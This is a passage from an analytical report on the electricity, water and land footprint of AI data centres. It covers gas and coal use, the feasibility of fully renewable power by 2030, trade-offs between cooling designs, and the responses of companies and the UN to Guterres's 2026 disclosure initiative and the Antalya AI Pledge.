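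The state has been friendlier. In March 2026 it issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven over the objections of the NAACP (2026), which complained that officials had held the hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from the people affected. The July order found that the temporary turbines had not broken Mississippi's rules and set a removal date for each, the last in July 2027. It also let 13 of them run past twelve months because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* reported that the company had removed 11 by late August. That matched the number due to leave that month. In November the state's permit board upheld the March permit after a two-day hearing, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

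SpaceX's AI business presents all this as a clean-up. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026) promises better emission controls, sound walls and a fixed timetable for removing the trailers. Those would help the neighbours, but a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant replaces the trailers. If Guterres meant that every building should physically run on renewable power, Colossus 2 alone would mean missing the target in 2030.

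### Planned gas plants

The Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, counted at least 74 planned gas plants of 100 megawatts or more that would serve data centres directly. *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers*, which the group published in July 2026, puts their combined capacity at 143 gigawatts and their greenhouse gas emissions at up to 662 million tons a year, about as much as Australia's. Texas has 32 of the 74, more than any other state (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

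That total is an upper limit rather than a forecast. Plants with 143 gigawatts of capacity, running every hour of the year, would generate about 1,250 terawatt-hours, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. If the emissions are in American short tons, dividing them by that output gives about 480 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is normal for gas turbines. The group therefore seems to have assumed that developers would build every plant and run it almost constantly.

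Many of the plants may never open. The IEA used satellite images to track 63 on-site power plants for data centres, totalling 50 gigawatts. In February 2026, work had not begun on 75 per cent of that capacity, and only about 5 per cent was complete. The agency expects between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to be running worldwide by 2030. At the campaigners' rate, that would emit roughly 70 to 125 million tons a year, though actual emissions would be lower because some turbines would be idle spares. This is still a lot of new fossil power, and Day and Chediak (2026), in *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, see it as a threat to the climate targets of the industry's largest companies. Their 20 per cent figure also depends on how many plants get built.

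### Coal plants that stay open

American companies planned to close 8.5 gigawatts of coal plants in 2025 but closed 2.6, the least since 2010. In *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026), the EIA, the US government's energy statistics office, attributes 4.8 gigawatts of the difference to delayed closures and 1.1 to cancelled ones. Emergency orders from the Department of Energy kept several of the plants open, as another EIA (2026) publication explains. The department claims to have saved more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*. That is nearly three times the EIA's total for delayed and cancelled closures in 2025, so the department is probably including plants due to close later.

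It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The National Mining Association, whose members sell coal, told S&P Global (2025) that demand from AI and data centres requires the "unassailable reliability offered by coal". The same article describes a coal unit in Colorado that was allowed to run for an extra year because the unit beside it had broken down. Data centres are one of several reasons for keeping coal plants open, and a convenient argument for a government that already favours coal.

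### Contracts for cleaner power

Data-centre operators also signed contracts in 2025 for more than 40 terawatt-hours a year of renewable electricity, the IEA estimates, about two-fifths of it in the United States. In Europe, such contracts grew from about 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2021 to nearly 15 in 2025. The technology sector accounted for around 40 per cent of the renewable power that companies contracted for worldwide in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency says the sector's contracts now equal almost half its electricity use, well above the 27 per cent that renewables physically supplied in 2024.

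Nuclear deals get more attention but will deliver little new power before the deadline:

| Buyer and supplier | Source | Size | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Constellation | Restarted reactor at Three Mile Island | 835 megawatts | 2027, planned |
| Amazon and Talen | Existing Susquehanna nuclear plant | up to 1,920 megawatts | Already running |
| Meta with Oklo, TerraPower, Vistra and others | New and existing reactors | over 6,000 megawatts | New small reactors around 2030 at the earliest |
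| Google and Ormat | Geothermal | up to 150 megawatts | Signed in 2026 |
| Meta and Sage Geosystems | Next-generation geothermal | up to 150 megawatts | Technology still in development |

Amazon's deal with Talen adds no generation by itself, because the plant already supplied other customers. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build in factories and ship to the site, account for most of the rest. Developers have announced 45 gigawatts of them for data centres, up from 25 at the end of 2024, but the IEA expects the first commercial ones only around 2030. Geothermal plants best match Guterres's wording, since they are renewable and run day and night, but the two in the table are small. At 90 per cent of full output, they would generate about 2.4 terawatt-hours a year, enough for two or three 100-megawatt data centres.

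One operator has also signed up for a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous record-holder, according to the IEA.

### How much more renewable power

If renewables supplied 27 per cent of the 448 terawatt-hours that UN University counted for 2025, they provided about 121. To cover all 945 terawatt-hours projected for 2030, they would need to add about 824. Under Gartner's higher forecast of over 1,200, they would need to add nearly 1,100.

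Growth in the world's renewable generation could cover the gap of 824 terawatt-hours. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives the IEA's forecast that renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year to 2030, mostly from solar power. Recent growth has been nearly as fast. Guterres said that wind and solar grew by more than world electricity demand in 2025. World demand is close to 28,000 terawatt-hours, so if it rose by 3 per cent that year, wind and solar added more than 830. The gap is therefore about one year's growth. Spread over 2026 to 2030, it comes to 165 terawatt-hours a year, or about a sixth of the forecast growth.

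But data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in demand. To get a sixth of the new renewable power, they would have to use some that would otherwise replace coal and gas for other customers. Supplying the 824 terawatt-hours from new plants would take about 470 gigawatts of solar panels running at a typical average of 20 per cent of full output, or about 270 gigawatts of wind turbines running at 35 per cent.

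Location makes the task harder. The IEA projects that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030. If renewables' share has stayed at 24 per cent, they now supply about 54 terawatt-hours and would need to supply some 370 more to meet all of that demand. That is over three times the increase the agency expected between 2024 and 2030. In China, the necessary increase is nearly three times the expected one.

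The calculation is simpler if companies only have to buy enough renewable electricity to match their total use over a year. Existing contracts cover roughly 230 terawatt-hours (TWh), so companies would need about 700 TWh more by 2030. That is 140 TWh a year, three and a half times what they signed for in 2025. They could fill part of the gap more cheaply with certificates.

### Power at night

The 100-megawatt data centre with the solar contract would need a battery that could deliver 1,600 megawatt-hours every night to get through the 16 dark hours on stored solar power. If the battery lost 15 per cent of the energy it stored, the solar farm would have to generate about 2,680 megawatt-hours a day to supply the 2,400 the data centre uses.

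Adding wind makes this much cheaper. If wind supplied a steady 50 megawatts, the battery would need to deliver only 800 megawatt-hours. But wind is not steady, and a battery that lasts one night cannot cover a calm, cloudy week, so the last part of the supply costs the most. The IEA calculates that a mix of wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80 per cent of a data centre's use hour by hour at about the same cost as annual matching. Getting close to 100 per cent costs noticeably more.

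Operators also want power for at least 99.999 per cent of the year, which allows about five minutes without it. No wind or solar farm can meet this standard alone. In practice, a data centre that relies on renewables keeps its grid connection, and the grid's gas and coal plants supply power when wind and solar fall short.

### Waits for a grid connection

A developer can build a data centre in one to two years, but expanding the grid to serve it often takes longer. Slow grid expansion also delays new wind and solar farms. In the IEA's high-growth scenario, data centres get about 45 per cent more new renewable generation by 2030 than in its main projection, but long connection queues leave fossil fuels to meet most of the demand beyond that.

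Companies build on-site gas plants mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but the plants work less well than their popularity suggests. Gas turbines are available for only 85 to 95 per cent of the year. If a developer powers a one-gigawatt data centre with twenty 50-megawatt turbines, each available 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all twenty are working at a given moment is about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20). The developer therefore has to buy spares, and the IEA estimates that the data centre would need 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines or more in total. With less reliable turbines, the electricity costs $180 to $220 a megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Louisiana and Texas can pay as little as $60 for grid power.

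### Turbines, transformers and batteries

It is also doubtful that new gas plants can be built quickly, because manufacturers can't keep up with turbine orders. Orders rose by about 70 per cent in 2025, and buyers now wait five years or more. Data centres are only partly responsible. The IEA could trace directly to data centres about a tenth of the some 54 gigawatts ordered in the United States that year, though another 24 gigawatts went to states with large or fast-growing data-centre demand.

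A shortage of gas turbines should help renewables, because a developer who orders a turbine today and gets it in 2031 has a good reason to consider solar panels and batteries, which avoid that wait. But solar farms, batteries and data centres all need transformers to change the voltage, and those are also scarce. The IEA also reports a severe shortage of the engineers and technicians who make and install such equipment. China has around 99 per cent of the manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, the most common type for storing grid power. An American company that wanted to run on solar power at night would depend heavily on Chinese factories, and both countries restrict trade in this kind of technology.

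### US policy

American policy works against the 2030 request in two ways. Department of Energy orders are keeping open coal plants that their owners had meant to close. Congress also passed a budget law in July 2025 that cuts support for wind and solar farms. Those that begin construction after 4 July 2026, eleven days after Guterres spoke, lose their main federal tax credits unless they are running by the end of 2027. Companies as rich as Google and Microsoft can pay the higher price that results, but fewer developers will have projects to sell them.

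The 2026 energy shock cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by nearly a fifth, which raised gas prices in Asia and Europe and led some countries there to switch to coal, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Renewables reduced the impact. Even before the shock, on-site gas power in Europe cost $190 to $300 a megawatt-hour, compared with about $150 for industrial grid power. Gas is much cheaper in the United States, which is the main reason nearly all the on-site projects are there.

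### What batteries and flexible computing can do

The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of their own batteries by 2030. If these could run for four hours, they would hold 80 to 100 gigawatt-hours. Running all the world's data centres on stored solar power for 16 hours would take about 1,700 gigawatt-hours. The batteries inside data centres are mostly meant for another purpose, though batteries elsewhere on the grid could supply more.

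Batteries can smooth sudden changes in a data centre's demand for power. When thousands of AI chips start a task together, their power use jumps. The IEA cites a case in which part of a training centre went from 6 megawatts to 30 in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine of the kind developers favour takes about five minutes to start and reach full output. A data centre that runs on gas therefore needs batteries too, which makes gas lose some of its advantage in simplicity.

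Operators could also move some computing to sunny hours. Training runs can pause at night, although people expect chatbots to answer at once. If the 100-megawatt data centre cut its power use by a fifth in the 16 dark hours and caught up during the day, its hourly renewable share would rise from 33 to 47 per cent. But it would need enough servers to draw 140 megawatts in the daytime, and many of them would sit idle at night. AI chips are so expensive that few companies would accept this just to use more solar power.

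Flexibility in power use is more useful in small amounts, because grids need their spare power plants and lines for only a few peak hours a year. A data centre that agreed to cut its use for 50 of those hours would be doing so for less than 1 per cent of the year, and a grid operator might connect it years sooner in return. The IEA recommends such deals, which would reduce the need for on-site gas but barely change the renewable share.

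### Whether 2030 is feasible

Like Guterres, Google seems to have thought a similar goal was possible when it set its own 2030 target. The IEA's finding on 80 per cent hourly matching is the best evidence for this view, because it shows that cost is not the main obstacle for most of the supply.

Sceptics stress reliability. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, argues that the most valuable power sources are those that perform when people need them most, and praises coal on that ground. That is a good reason to keep some plants in reserve but a poor one to run them all year, since a plant that runs for a few hundred hours emits far less than one that runs continuously.

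The IEA's projection is a more serious problem for the 2030 date. The agency expects renewables to grow strongly but still supply just over a third of data centres' electricity that year. To reach 100 per cent, companies would need at least another 640 terawatt-hours of renewable generation beyond that forecast, with about four years left. The richest companies could buy enough renewable electricity to match their annual use, but running every data centre on renewable power is not achievable by 2030.

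A company that started now could get much more than a third of the power for its new sites from renewables. Solar farms and batteries can be built without the five-year wait for a gas turbine. Texas, where 32 of the 74 gas plants are planned, has some of the best wind and sunshine in the United States.

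## What renewable power does to water and land use

Switching data centres to renewable power would cut their carbon emissions, but it could raise or lower the water and land footprints that Guterres also asked about, depending on the renewable source. His two requests can therefore conflict. Aczel and colleagues discuss this conflict prominently in the UN University report.

### Brazil, Sweden and Switzerland

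The starkest example is bioenergy, which means burning wood, crops or plant waste to make electricity. Replacing coal with bioenergy cuts the carbon footprint by 72 per cent on average, but uses more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land.

Whole countries show the same pattern. Brazil's electricity needs nearly three times the average water and land, but its carbon footprint is 77 per cent below the average. Sweden and Switzerland also have high water footprints, and their carbon footprints are about 90 per cent below the average. Britain's land footprint per kilowatt-hour is over four times the average, probably in large part because its power stations burn so much wood. Grids that rely on fossil fuels tend to emit more carbon but need less water and land.

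Suppose a company can run a terawatt-hour of computing in either Brazil or the United States. It starts from the report's world average of 422 grams per kilowatt-hour and adjusts for each grid:

Brazil: 1 billion kilowatt-hours × 422 grams × 0.23 = about 97,000 tonnes

United States: 1 billion kilowatt-hours × 422 grams × 0.82 = about 346,000 tonnes

Choosing Brazil would avoid about 249,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but the electricity there has a water footprint of 29 billion litres, compared with 3 to 6 billion in the United States. That is roughly 100 extra litres of water for every kilogram of CO2 equivalent avoided. The land footprint would be about 45 square kilometres in Brazil and well under 15 in the United States. If the company published only its carbon emissions and on-site water use, as most large operators do, choosing Brazil would look like a pure improvement.

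### Which renewable sources need water

Dams and energy crops cause most of the conflict between renewable power and water and land use. Castrillo Melguizo, Iglesias Blanco and colleagues (2026) collected typical figures for each power source in *Wattnet*, a tool that tracks the footprint of European electricity every 15 minutes. Life-cycle figures include the fuel and the construction of the plant.

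| Source | Carbon, life cycle (grams per kWh) | Water at the plant (litres per kWh) | Water, life cycle (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 936 | 1.57 | 2.86 |
| Gas | 434 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Nuclear | 5 | 2.04 | 2.26 |
| Biomass | 230 | 1.97 | 222 |
| Hydropower with a reservoir | 11 | 32.81 | 32.81 |
| Hydropower on a flowing river | 11 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Solar panels | 37 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Onshore wind | 12 | 0 | 0.18 |

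A company that replaced coal power with onshore wind would cut the life-cycle carbon emissions of its electricity by about 99 per cent and the water use by 94 per cent. With solar panels, the cuts would be 96 and 80 per cent. If half of the terawatt-hour in the example came from wind and half from solar, it would account for about 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 0.4 billion litres of water, less of each than the same amount of electricity from either the Brazilian or the American grid.

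Bioenergy's water use looks bad only if the analyst counts the water used to grow the plants. At the power station, biomass needs about a quarter more water than coal. Burning biomass also releases about a third more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than burning coal, so it saves carbon only if the analyst credits the carbon that the plants absorbed. An operator can't fairly use the life-cycle figure for carbon and the power-station figure for water.

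The IEA expects most of the growth in renewable generation to 2030 to come from solar power, so new supply conflicts less with limiting water use than UN University's examples suggest. Germany already gets about 40 per cent of its electricity from wind and sun and less than half a per cent from hydropower reservoirs, and Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues find that its electricity has a low water footprint. Brazil's figures reflect plants built decades ago, so they are a poor guide to what a company in Texas would buy now.

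### Dams that lose water anyway

A region's ranking for water use can reverse depending on whether evaporation from reservoirs is counted. Northern Sweden generates 68 per cent of its electricity from reservoirs and 31 per cent from wind. If reservoir power is counted as using 32.81 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the region's average is over 22 litres, among the highest in Europe.

*Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, a University of Michigan study (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026), gives hydropower a water footprint of zero because running the turbines hardly changes evaporation. By this rule, northern Sweden's average water footprint would be close to zero, among the lowest in Europe.

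Castrillo Melguizo and colleagues accept the physical point and add that a data centre therefore saves little of this water by moving its computing to another hour. They keep the high figure because they describe the footprint of the whole supply, while Alston and colleagues ask what one more data centre changes. For a company choosing a site on a grid with old dams, zero is the better estimate, unless the company's demand helps to justify a new dam.

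The type of hydropower a country has also matters. UN University puts the water use of Swiss electricity above 20 litres per kilowatt-hour, but *Wattnet* puts it at 9.3 litres on average in 2024, with peaks of around 20. The most likely reason for the difference is that *Wattnet* separates reservoirs from plants on flowing rivers, which lose almost no water, and also counts the electricity Switzerland imports.

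### The ground between the turbines

Wind power has small carbon and water footprints, but its land footprint could be large. Aczel and colleagues list onshore wind, bioenergy and hydropower as sources that need a lot of land, but they don't say whether they count the ground between the turbines.

A wind farm's land use per kilowatt-hour can differ a hundredfold depending on whether one counts the whole site or only the foundations and access roads. A hypothetical wind farm with 65 turbines of 5 megawatts each, running at 35 per cent of full output, generates about one terawatt-hour a year. At one square kilometre per turbine, the whole site covers 65 square kilometres, or 650 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, which is more than four times UN University's world average of 154. If the foundations and access roads take up one hectare per turbine, they cover 0.65 square kilometres, or 6.5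 square centimetres per kilowatt-hour, about 4 per cent of the average.

Both figures are useful, because people who object to the view care about the whole site, while a farmer who goes on growing wheat between the turbines has lost only the hectare. Most other sources leave less room for other land uses. A reservoir permanently floods its valley, and a field of energy crops can't also grow food. Solar panels cover much more of their site than turbines do, though sheep can graze under them and panels on a warehouse roof need no new land.

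A total in hectares is therefore hard to interpret without details of the kind of land and what happens on it. Ten hectares of solar panels would look the same in the footprint Guterres asked for whether they were built on an old quarry or on cleared forest.

### Where a litre matters

1News' *Is the AI water panic real* (2026), a critical reply to the UN University report, objects that evaporation doesn't destroy water, which returns to earth elsewhere. That is true globally, but it doesn't help a town whose river is low in August. UN University gives the example of Google's data centre in Mesa, Arizona, which has a permit to use 5.5 billion litres a year. That is less than a fifth of the water footprint of the terawatt-hour in Brazil, but Mesa is in a desert, where water is scarce.

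Alston and colleagues measure local pressure as depletion:

depletion = water consumed in a river basin ÷ (water consumed + water still available)

A data centre that consumes 5 billion litres of water a year raises depletion by five percentage points in a basin with a total of 100 billion litres a year, and by half a point in a basin with 1,000 billion.

The researchers modelled three data centres proposed in southeast Michigan, with a combined maximum demand of 4.6 gigawatts. In the model, the three raise depletion by 6.7 points in one basin and 2.6 in another. When the researchers spread the same data centres across the state, total water consumption barely changed, at 124 billion litres a year, but the largest rise in any basin fell to 2.8 points.

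Power stations accounted for 43 per cent of that water, nearly all of it in basins without a data centre. In one of these basins, depletion rose by about 1.5 percentage points from 4.4 per cent. The rise was concentrated in July, August and September, when the river is low and demand for electricity is high. An annual figure would not show this seasonal pattern, and a report on the data centre's own basin would not include the rise at all. Depletion is still modest because Michigan has a lot of water. The model also simplifies the state's grid to four regions, so it is better evidence that the water use spreads to other basins than of exactly which basins are affected.

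*ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of the water used by supercomputers, notes that water scarcity can vary significantly from one kilometre to the next. Even measuring scarcity by river basin may therefore be too coarse.

### Cooling with water or with electricity

Cooling a data centre with air instead of water involves a similar trade-off, saving water on site but using more electricity. Alston and colleagues compared designs for a data centre in southeast Michigan with 200 megawatts of computing equipment. The carbon row below shows their electricity figures multiplied by the average American intensity of 346 grams.

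| Per year | Water-cooled | Mixed | Air-cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 3.08 | 2.76 | 4.06 |
| Water on site (billion litres) | 6.45 | 3.20 | 0.21 |
| Water at power stations (billion litres) | 4.48 | 3.98 | 5.91 |
| Total water (billion litres) | 10.93 | 7.19 | 6.12 |
| Carbon (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | about 1.07 | about 0.95 | about 1.40 |

Switching a data centre from water cooling to air cooling cuts the water used on site by 97 per cent and raises electricity use by 32 per cent. Total water use, including at power stations, still falls by 44 per cent, but the owner's carbon emissions rise by about 340,000 tonnes a year. The switch leaves more water for the town beside the data centre but less for people near the power stations.

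Whether the switch saves water overall depends on the grid. The air-cooled design saves 6.24 billion litres on site but uses 0.98 terawatt-hours more electricity, so total water use falls only if power stations consume less than about 6.4 litres per kilowatt-hour. The plants that respond in the Michigan model consume about 1.5 litres, so the switch would save water there. At UN University's world average of almost ten litres, it would increase total water use. Because of the disagreement over reservoirs, an engineer could choose a different cooling system depending on which average she looked up.

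The savings in Michigan are probably too large to apply to a new AI data centre. Alston and colleagues used worst-case efficiency figures for both designs. Their totals imply a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of about 1.8 with water cooling and 2.3 with air cooling, while Amazon reports 1.14. A more efficient data centre has less water to save, and generating the extra electricity for air cooling can consume more water than is saved.

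The mixed design uses outside air when the weather allows and water the rest of the time. It needs the least electricity of the three and half as much water on site as the water-cooled design, which suggests that an operator can sometimes reduce both. But the comparison favours the mixed design because the researchers used best-case figures for air-cooled days. It also ran on air for only a quarter of the year, and on just 3 per cent of days in December, because Michigan's winter air was too humid for the limits they set. Real systems can do better by mixing in warm air from the servers.

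Saving water by cooling data centres with air could require much more electricity worldwide. Rystad Energy's highest and lowest forecasts of cooling water use in 2030, as reported in Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*, differ by 256 billion litres. If operators saved all that water by switching to air cooling, at the Michigan rate of extra electricity per litre saved, they would need about 40 terawatt-hours more electricity, or 4 per cent of what the IEA projects all data centres will use that year.

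Wind and solar power would ease this conflict. If solar panels physically supplied the air-cooled design, at 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour, its total water use would be about 0.6 billion litres a year, 94 per cent less than the water-cooled design uses on Michigan's grid. This would require more land and equipment, since the extra 0.98 terawatt-hours that air cooling needs is almost the entire output of the 65-turbine wind farm. If a solar contract matched the data centre's electricity use only as an annual total, coal and gas plants would still consume water to supply it every night.

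### What a company would have to publish

Company-wide totals for carbon, water and land would hide most of these trade-offs, even in the standardised units that UNRIC calls for. A company could cut its water use in Ireland, raise it by the same amount in Arizona and report no change.

An AI company would have to publish each data centre's electricity use, on-site water consumption and type of cooling, so that readers could see whether it had saved water by using more power. PUE and water usage effectiveness are informative together, but either can mislead alone. The figures should be monthly. Alston and colleagues want reports by river basin and for periods shorter than a year, covering total depletion as well as the volume consumed.

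The company would also have to name the sources of its electricity, separating reservoir hydropower from hydropower on flowing rivers, and bioenergy from crops from bioenergy from waste. Renewable sources in the *Wattnet* table range from 0.04 to 222 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The company should report indirect water use with and without evaporation from reservoirs, and land use with and without the ground between wind turbines. Both versions are valid, but a reader who sees only one can't tell which it is.

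No company can say for certain which power stations increase their output when its servers start up, but researchers can estimate this if they know how much electricity each site uses and when. Microsoft's table already lists annual electricity use and water withdrawals for 29 locations, so much of the remaining work is to give monthly figures, add water consumption and state how each site is cooled.

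## How companies, governments and UN bodies responded

No AI company appears to have publicly endorsed, joined or rejected Guterres's AI Environmental Transparency Initiative between 23 June and early December 2026. The direct replies came from an environmental research organisation and from UN University, whose report had inspired the request. Companies and governments took positions on AI's environmental footprint during those months, but mostly on other occasions, especially at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November.

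### The first replies

The industry had no chance to prepare a response. *UN chief urges AI industry to quit fossil fuels* (Schonhardt, 2026) cites a UN official as saying that the UN announced the initiative without asking companies for input. St. John's report of the speech quotes no company. The National's headline (2026) called the initiative a "green charter", but Guterres had not published a charter or any other document for companies to sign.

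The World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation based in Washington, responded on the day of the speech. In *UN Secretary-General Guterres' Special Address at London Climate Action Week* (2026), WRI's president, Ani Dasgupta, supported the call and said companies must disclose climate, land and water impacts "for every AI product and service". He wanted buyers to see the true impact of what they were paying for, and governments to be able to regulate or buy differently.

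Dasgupta's version is much stricter than Guterres's. A company could answer Guterres with one total for all its systems, but Dasgupta would want separate figures for a chatbot, a video generator and a coding agent. Separate figures would be more useful to buyers, since a coding agent's task takes hundreds of times as much electricity as a short chat answer. They would also be harder to produce, because a company would have to divide the water and land footprints of shared buildings among its products.

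Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University report, called the initiative "a gift" to the industry and "an opportunity to be proactive instead of reactive". In UN University's release, he said companies now have a "golden chance" to correct misperceptions caused by disinformation campaigns against AI. Guterres had made a similar argument to Husain after the speech.

The argument for disclosure is persuasive for a company whose real footprint is smaller than people think. Google, for instance, had good reason to publish a low figure for its median text prompt. The argument is weaker for a company building large gas plants, since accurate figures might only confirm its critics' fears. Published data could also correct Madani's own report, whose water total is far higher than IEA figures imply.

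### July and September

Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, came closer to endorsing the call than anyone else at a large operator when she told Axios she favoured universal disclosure and a single standard. But Axios says it interviewed her before "the UN announcement", so her remarks don't count as a reply. The article is from July, and the phrase could mean either Guterres's London speech or his restatement of the call that month. In the quoted remarks, Hurst mentions neither Guterres nor his 2030 request.

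In the restatement, Guterres called on technology companies to publish the "full footprint" of their data centres, again including carbon, water and land. "AI may feel intangible — but its footprint is not", he said. Axios, which does not name the occasion, describes the statement as a repeat of the June initiative, with no new details of how it would work. Its article came out after Microsoft's environmental report of 9 July.

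By July, Guterres's wording had changed slightly, at least in Axios's paraphrase. In London he had asked AI companies about their "systems", and now he asked technology companies about their data centres. The July wording applies more easily to Google or Microsoft, which own data centres and meter them. A developer such as OpenAI could more easily reply that the data centres it uses belong to someone else.

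Guterres had also promised in London to convene world leaders before COP31. According to PYMNTS, the purpose was to reduce dependence on fossil fuels and support a just transition, one that treats workers and poorer countries fairly. There seems to be no public record of progress on the AI initiative at that September meeting, or of a company making a commitment there.

By early December the initiative did not appear to have a secretariat, a reporting template, a date for first disclosures or a list of signatories. The lack of a template is the biggest practical problem. UN University says the initiative is meant to make impacts "comparable across companies", which is impossible while Amazon reports water withdrawn and Google reports water consumed. A company that wanted to take part could only publish its figures and say it was doing so at Guterres's request. None of the four large operators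 appears to have said this in its latest environmental report.

### The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge

The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, addressed the subject separately. It launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November with Turkey, which held the COP31 presidency. Turkey had released the text in October and invited governments, companies and other organisations to sign.

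ITU (2026) divides the pledge into four "pillars": sustainable power and infrastructure, responsible design and purchasing, assessment and reporting, and support for using AI against climate change, particularly in developing countries. Neither ITU's launch release nor the main text of the pledge mentions Guterres's initiative, although the pledge and the initiative both cover power and reporting.

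The COP31 pledge cites several earlier agreements, including *Environmental sustainability of artificial intelligence systems*, a resolution that the UN Environment Assembly adopted in 2025. All UN member states belong to the assembly, so governments had collectively taken up AI's environmental footprint before Guterres spoke in London. But the assembly's resolutions do not bind companies, and the pledge lists this one in a footnote without building on it.

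The table compares the main text of the pledge with Guterres's requests.

| | Guterres, June 2026 | Antalya pledge, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Every major AI company | Any government, company or organisation that signs |
| Disclosure | Measure and publish the full impact of its systems | Support assessment and reporting, for example by sharing data |
| Footprints to report | Carbon, water and land | None named in the reporting clause |
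| Method | None named | International standards; L.1801 is one example |
| Amount of clean power | Enough for every data centre | A larger share than before |
| Kind of power | Renewable | Zero- and low-emission |
| Deadline | 2030 for power, none for disclosure | None |
| Follow-up | None announced | Collective review at each COP from 2027 to 2030 |

### The power clause

Signatories commit to building and powering AI infrastructure sustainably, "for example by" increasing the share that runs on zero- and low-emission energy. This wording would allow nuclear power, while Guterres's request for renewable energy left it unclear whether nuclear would count. The text does not define "low-emission", so a signatory might also try to count a gas plant that captures part of its carbon.

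A company's emissions can also rise while its share of low-emission electricity rises. Suppose a company uses 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, 3 of them from low-emission sources. If it grows to 30 terawatt-hours and gets 10 of them from such sources, its share rises from 30 to 33 per cent. It has done what the clause describes, but its use of other power, mostly coal and gas, has risen from 7 terawatt-hours to 20.

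The IEA already expects the low-emission share of data centres' electricity to rise a little by 2030, so the industry as a whole may meet the pledge's terms without signing it. A signatory could comply by following that trend, whereas Guterres asked for a complete switch to renewable power within four years.

The clause is broader than Guterres's request in other ways, covering efficient cooling, water efficiency and the connection of data centres to the grid. It also mentions "appropriately allocating" the cost of new infrastructure, including transmission upgrades. Households might otherwise pay for a data centre's power lines through their bills, but the text leaves each signatory to decide what is appropriate.

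### The reporting clause

A company can sign the pledge without promising to publish its own footprint. The reporting clause commits signatories to "support" assessment and reporting, for example through international cooperation on the necessary skills and technical infrastructure, and by "facilitating the sharing of implementation results and data" where national circumstances and laws allow. Guterres was vague about method, but he clearly asked each company to measure its impact and publish the result.

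The pledge is better on method because it points signatories to existing standards, including the ITU's L.1801, though that guideline does not require figures for water or land. Its introduction acknowledges AI's growing demand for water, land, electricity and critical materials, but the reporting clause lists none of them.

Signatories affirm that the pledge's objectives are "voluntary and non-prescriptive" and "create no new obligations". They also affirm that they will carry out the objectives in line with national priorities and laws, including those on data sharing and disclosure. A government that keeps data-centre figures confidential could therefore sign without changing its rules.

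### The optional commitments

The annex for governments contains stronger language than the main text. Governments can tick boxes for additional commitments, among them:

- A1: to "progressively request" that providers of AI systems and services disclose energy and environmental data
- A2: to begin publishing a national inventory of the energy use and emissions of information technology, with AI to be included later
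- B1: to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on zero- and low-emission energy
- B2: to adopt guidelines or purchasing rules for data centres and hardware, covering energy, water, cooling, repair and electronic waste

Commitment A1 includes energy, which Guterres left out of his official list. B1 could achieve more than his appeal if a large government turned it into a law with a date, because companies would have to obey. But the annex does not set a date, and a government that ticks a box indicates only its "interest and priorities".

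A government that agrees to both measures would eventually "require" companies to use cleaner power but only "request" their data. A regulator would ordinarily do the reverse, since it needs the data to check what power a company uses.

Mehmet Fatih Kacır, industry minister of the host country, Turkey, said at the launch that Turkey aims to have at least one gigawatt of data-centre capacity by 2030 and to get at least 60 per cent of the electricity from low-carbon sources through long-term contracts. Anadolu Agency's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı, 271 somut taahhüt* (2026) reports that the plan dates from June. At full power, one gigawatt would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, of which up to 3.5 could come from coal and gas under the target. The target is respectable for a country starting to build data centres, but it falls well short of what Guterres asked of companies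 for the same year.

Kacır also said that the pledge had attracted 80 endorsements and 271 "concrete commitments" by the morning of the launch, or about 3.4 per endorser. The total is not very informative, because a promise to train people in AI skills may count the same as one to require clean power. Neither Anadolu Agency nor the UN News report in allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026) breaks the commitments down by type.

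### Yearly reviews

The annual review is the pledge's main advantage over the London initiative, which had no follow-up. Signatories will review their progress at each UN climate conference until 2030, starting with COP32 at the end of 2027. The ITU's Green Digital Action programme will help to "review and showcase progress".

UN officials have described signatories' accountability more strongly than the text justifies. The ITU's release says annual tracking will ensure accountability, and allAfrica reports that the agency has committed to holding participants accountable. Its deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, said implementation would be the real test. But the text invites signatories to assess their "collective progress", so a signatory that did nothing could go unnoticed if others made progress. The text does not mention penalties, audits or removal from the list.

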